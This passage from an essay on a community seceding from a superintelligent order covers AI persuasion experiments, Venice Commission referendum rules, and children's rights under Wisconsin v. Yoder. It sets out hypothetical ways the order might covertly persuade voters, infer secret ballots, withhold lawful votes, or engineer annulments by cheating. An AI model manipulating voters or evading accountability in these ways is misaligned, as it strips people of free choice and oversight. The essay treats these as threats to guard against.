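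Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

These experiments suggest that a government could tip a close referendum by having an AI talk to wavering voters in the last few days. They don't show how many votes it could move, because they measured agreement on a scale rather than votes, and people may hold firmer views about which state they belong to than about a policy proposal. Participants had also volunteered for paid surveys and heard only one side in each conversation, from a stranger, whereas voters in a referendum would hear two campaigns and argue with their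 families.

In other ways the experiments probably understate the danger. They tested models from 2025 and 2026, which are far weaker than a superintelligence, in conversations of about 15 minutes. Members of the community might have talked to the order's systems every day since childhood. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the effects of repeated conversations add up as a question for future research.

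### The Venice Commission's rules

The main European benchmark for a fair referendum is the *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) by the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe. The Council's Congress of Local and Regional Authorities endorsed the code the same year. Under the code, the authorities are expected to be strictly neutral in an election, but in a referendum they may state a view, as long as they give voters balanced information and don't campaign one-sidedly or with public money.

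| Rule in the code | How well it would work under the superintelligent order |
|---|---|
| An impartial body checks that the question is clear | Well, if the body is human and can reject the order's wording |
| Voters receive balanced written information at least two weeks before the vote | Well, because both sides can examine a fixed text that everyone receives |
| Observers from both sides watch the voting and the count | Well, with paper ballots |
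| Authorities don't campaign with public money | Badly, because persuasion costs the order almost nothing |
| Voters can identify where a campaign message comes from | Well for leaflets and meetings, badly online |
| The ballot is secret | Only partly, because the order could guess many people's votes |
| Courts or commissions punish breaches and can annul the result | Badly, because nobody could make the order pay a penalty |

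The rule on public money works in ordinary states because persuasion is expensive. The canvassers in the experiments earned £140 an hour, so a government couldn't use them without spending money. An AI can hold 100,000 conversations at very little cost, so the community would need to limit the number of conversations instead of the amount spent.

A secret ballot protects voters from punishment because nobody knows how they voted. An order that had observed someone since birth might be able to infer their vote without seeing the ballot. By assumption it wouldn't retaliate, but voters couldn't verify that, and fear of retaliation could change how they voted.

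The Venice Commission's 2024 declaration on elections extends equality of opportunity to the use of AI in campaigns, according to the commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts*. But such a rule relies on a state that can police the campaigners, and in the community's case the AI is the state that would have to do this.

The code also forbids any referendum that the law does not provide for. The superintelligent order could therefore prevent a lawful vote by never passing a law that allows one. The community's right to hold a vote would have to be in the order's constitution before anyone wanted to use it.

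### Silence, equal help, human campaigns and a trial

The superintelligence could reasonably refuse to advise people how to vote, but not to answer questions about what it would do afterwards. Saying nothing about the vote would be the simplest way to keep it from persuading anyone, but would also deprive voters of the best available forecasts and of any promise about trade or return. Silence wouldn't be neutral either, since the order would keep running good hospitals throughout the campaign.

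Giving each campaign equal help from a superintelligence may not make the vote fair. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides depend on the same kind of AI, power may shift to its supplier, who can decide what the AI will and won't argue. The leave campaign would be relying on its opponent for its best arguments. Two superintelligent persuaders might cancel each other out, or they might overwhelm voters with claims that nobody could check. Equal help would be more useful for checking claims, with each side free to submit the other's for verification.

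Human-run campaigns would remove most of the AI's advantage in speed and volume. People would persuade and mislead each other at meetings, on doorsteps and in leaflets, but no single source would be talking privately to every voter. The rule would be difficult to enforce online, where a message that appears to come from a neighbour might come from an AI, which is a good reason to keep the campaign on paper and in person as far as possible.

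A trial period is the only one of these remedies that gives voters first-hand evidence. If the community ran its clinics, schools and lower courts for three years before the final vote, people could see how well they worked. The delay would also weaken the effect of any single persuasive conversation, although the order could keep talking to people throughout.

But a trial can't reveal much about rare disasters. If the water system had a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, it would get through a three-year trial without failing 94 per cent of the time. The order would also influence the results, because it could quietly fix every problem or be slow to help. So both campaigns should be able to inspect a record of each time it stepped in.

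The best arrangement seems to combine several of these. The order would publish one written forecast and one set of promises, and a human panel would send both to every household with comments from each campaign. The order would not otherwise discuss the vote with anyone in private, and the final vote would follow the trial. This arrangement still depends on the order keeping its word, since people could audit only the conversations they could see.

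### Whether doubt counts against both results

A vote that the order might have manipulated can still be evidence of what people want, and a result is stronger evidence when manipulation in its favour was less likely. Suppose that, before the vote, a majority for leaving and a majority for staying are equally likely. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone has secretly fixed the result in favour of staying and a 10 per cent chance that someone has fixed it in favour of leaving. Otherwise the vote shows what people want. A result for staying would then match what most people want 75 per cent of the time, and a result for leaving 87.5 per cent of the time.

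So a result deserves the most doubt when the likeliest manipulator wants it. If the order wants to keep the community, a vote to leave is good evidence of what people want, because they chose it despite the pressure. But the order might prefer to be rid of a troublesome region, or a rival superintelligence might want to break up the order's territory, and then a vote to leave would deserve more suspicion. The voters' leaders could mislead them too, though probably with less skill.

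The order continues to govern whether a court annuls a vote to stay or a vote to leave, so annulment affects who governs only when the vote was to leave. The code lets an appeal body annul a referendum when irregularities "may have affected the outcome", which would be true of almost any vote under a government that can persuade people unnoticed. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for the leading candidate. Romanians could vote again within six months. Without a deadline for a new vote, an order could block every attempt to leave by cheating and letting people discover it, so that the result is annulled.

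If a vote is annulled, a new vote should therefore follow by a fixed date, with closer supervision. Automatic independence would be the wrong penalty for interference, because the leave campaign would gain by faking evidence of it.

The superintelligence may also have shaped what people want over decades, so that even an honest vote would reflect its influence. This concern applies to votes to stay as much as to votes to leave. Someone the order raised to be content is no more independent than someone whose parents taught her to resent it. On Beran's theory, staying shows consent only if people could have refused, and a manipulated vote to stay would give the order no better claim to their consent than no vote at all. Wellman's theory is less exposed to this problem because he doesn't base a state's authority on consent.

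### People who had no choice

A free and informed vote would still bind people who took no part in it, above all children. Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in its 2014 independence referendum, and the community could do the same, but younger children would still have no vote.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade because they thought high school would draw the children away from the faith. The court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It found that missing one or two years of school wouldn't stop the children from supporting themselves or carrying out the duties of citizens.

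Justice William Douglas partially dissented. He thought the child's future was at stake, not the parents', and that courts should ask the children what they wanted. According to Morgan (1986) in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. Justice Byron White joined the majority but noted that many Amish children leave the community as adults and have to make their way outside it. Raley (2011) argues in *Yoder Revisited* that the courts should overturn the decision, which he says has denied tens of thousands of people a high school education.

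The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the case in a 1980 essay on what he called the child's right to an open future. Some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, belong only to adults, but Feinberg held that other people can violate them while the person is still a child. Someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates the right to walk down the street that the baby would have had later. In his view, adults must therefore hold such rights in trust by keeping the child's important options open until she can choose for herself.

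Feinberg nevertheless accepted the court's decision, because two years of school made little difference to the children but might be crucial to the survival of the Amish. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds this inconsistent, since a teenager who leaves school at 14 may never go back.

Millum's more basic objection, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), is that Feinberg's reasoning seems to require keeping open every option that an adult might permissibly choose, which no parent could do. A right to only a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but Feinberg gives no method for deciding which options belong in that range. Millum also thinks the example of the baby's legs is misleading, because cutting them off violates the baby's present right to an intact body.

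No decision about secession could keep every option open. Children who leave with the community lose the chance to grow up under the superintelligence's protection, while those who stay miss growing up in a self-governing society. Counting options wouldn't settle which loss is worse.

The community can still answer Millum's question about which options matter, at least in part, from its own argument for leaving. Its members claim that people may choose the government they live under, so they can't consistently raise children who are unable to make that choice. They would owe their children enough schooling to study or work under the order, a fair account of life there, and freedom to go. A year there at 17 or 18 might teach them more than lessons would. If the community could survive only by keeping its children ignorant, its survival would be a poor reason to do so, because its claim to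 exist rests on its members' choice.

A high rate of young people staying wouldn't prove that they were free to leave. By most estimates, more than 80 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults, but leaving is hard for someone with eight years of schooling. The community should look at what happens to those who leave, such as whether they find work and can visit their parents.

The order has the same duty in the other direction, and it may be harder to fulfil. Someone who moves from the community to the order needs to learn fairly little, because a superintelligence can look after almost anyone. But a person raised under the order who wants human government needs others who share that wish, including some who know how to run a court or a hospital. The order would have to keep offering that training to the children of those who voted to stay, even if hardly any of them used it to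 leave.

Regular votes would also give later generations a say. If 3,000 people reached voting age each year in an electorate of 200,000, then after 33 years about half the voters would have been too young to take part in the original decision. A vote every 25 years or so on whether to rejoin the order would let each generation decide for itself, if it still had the skills to choose either way.
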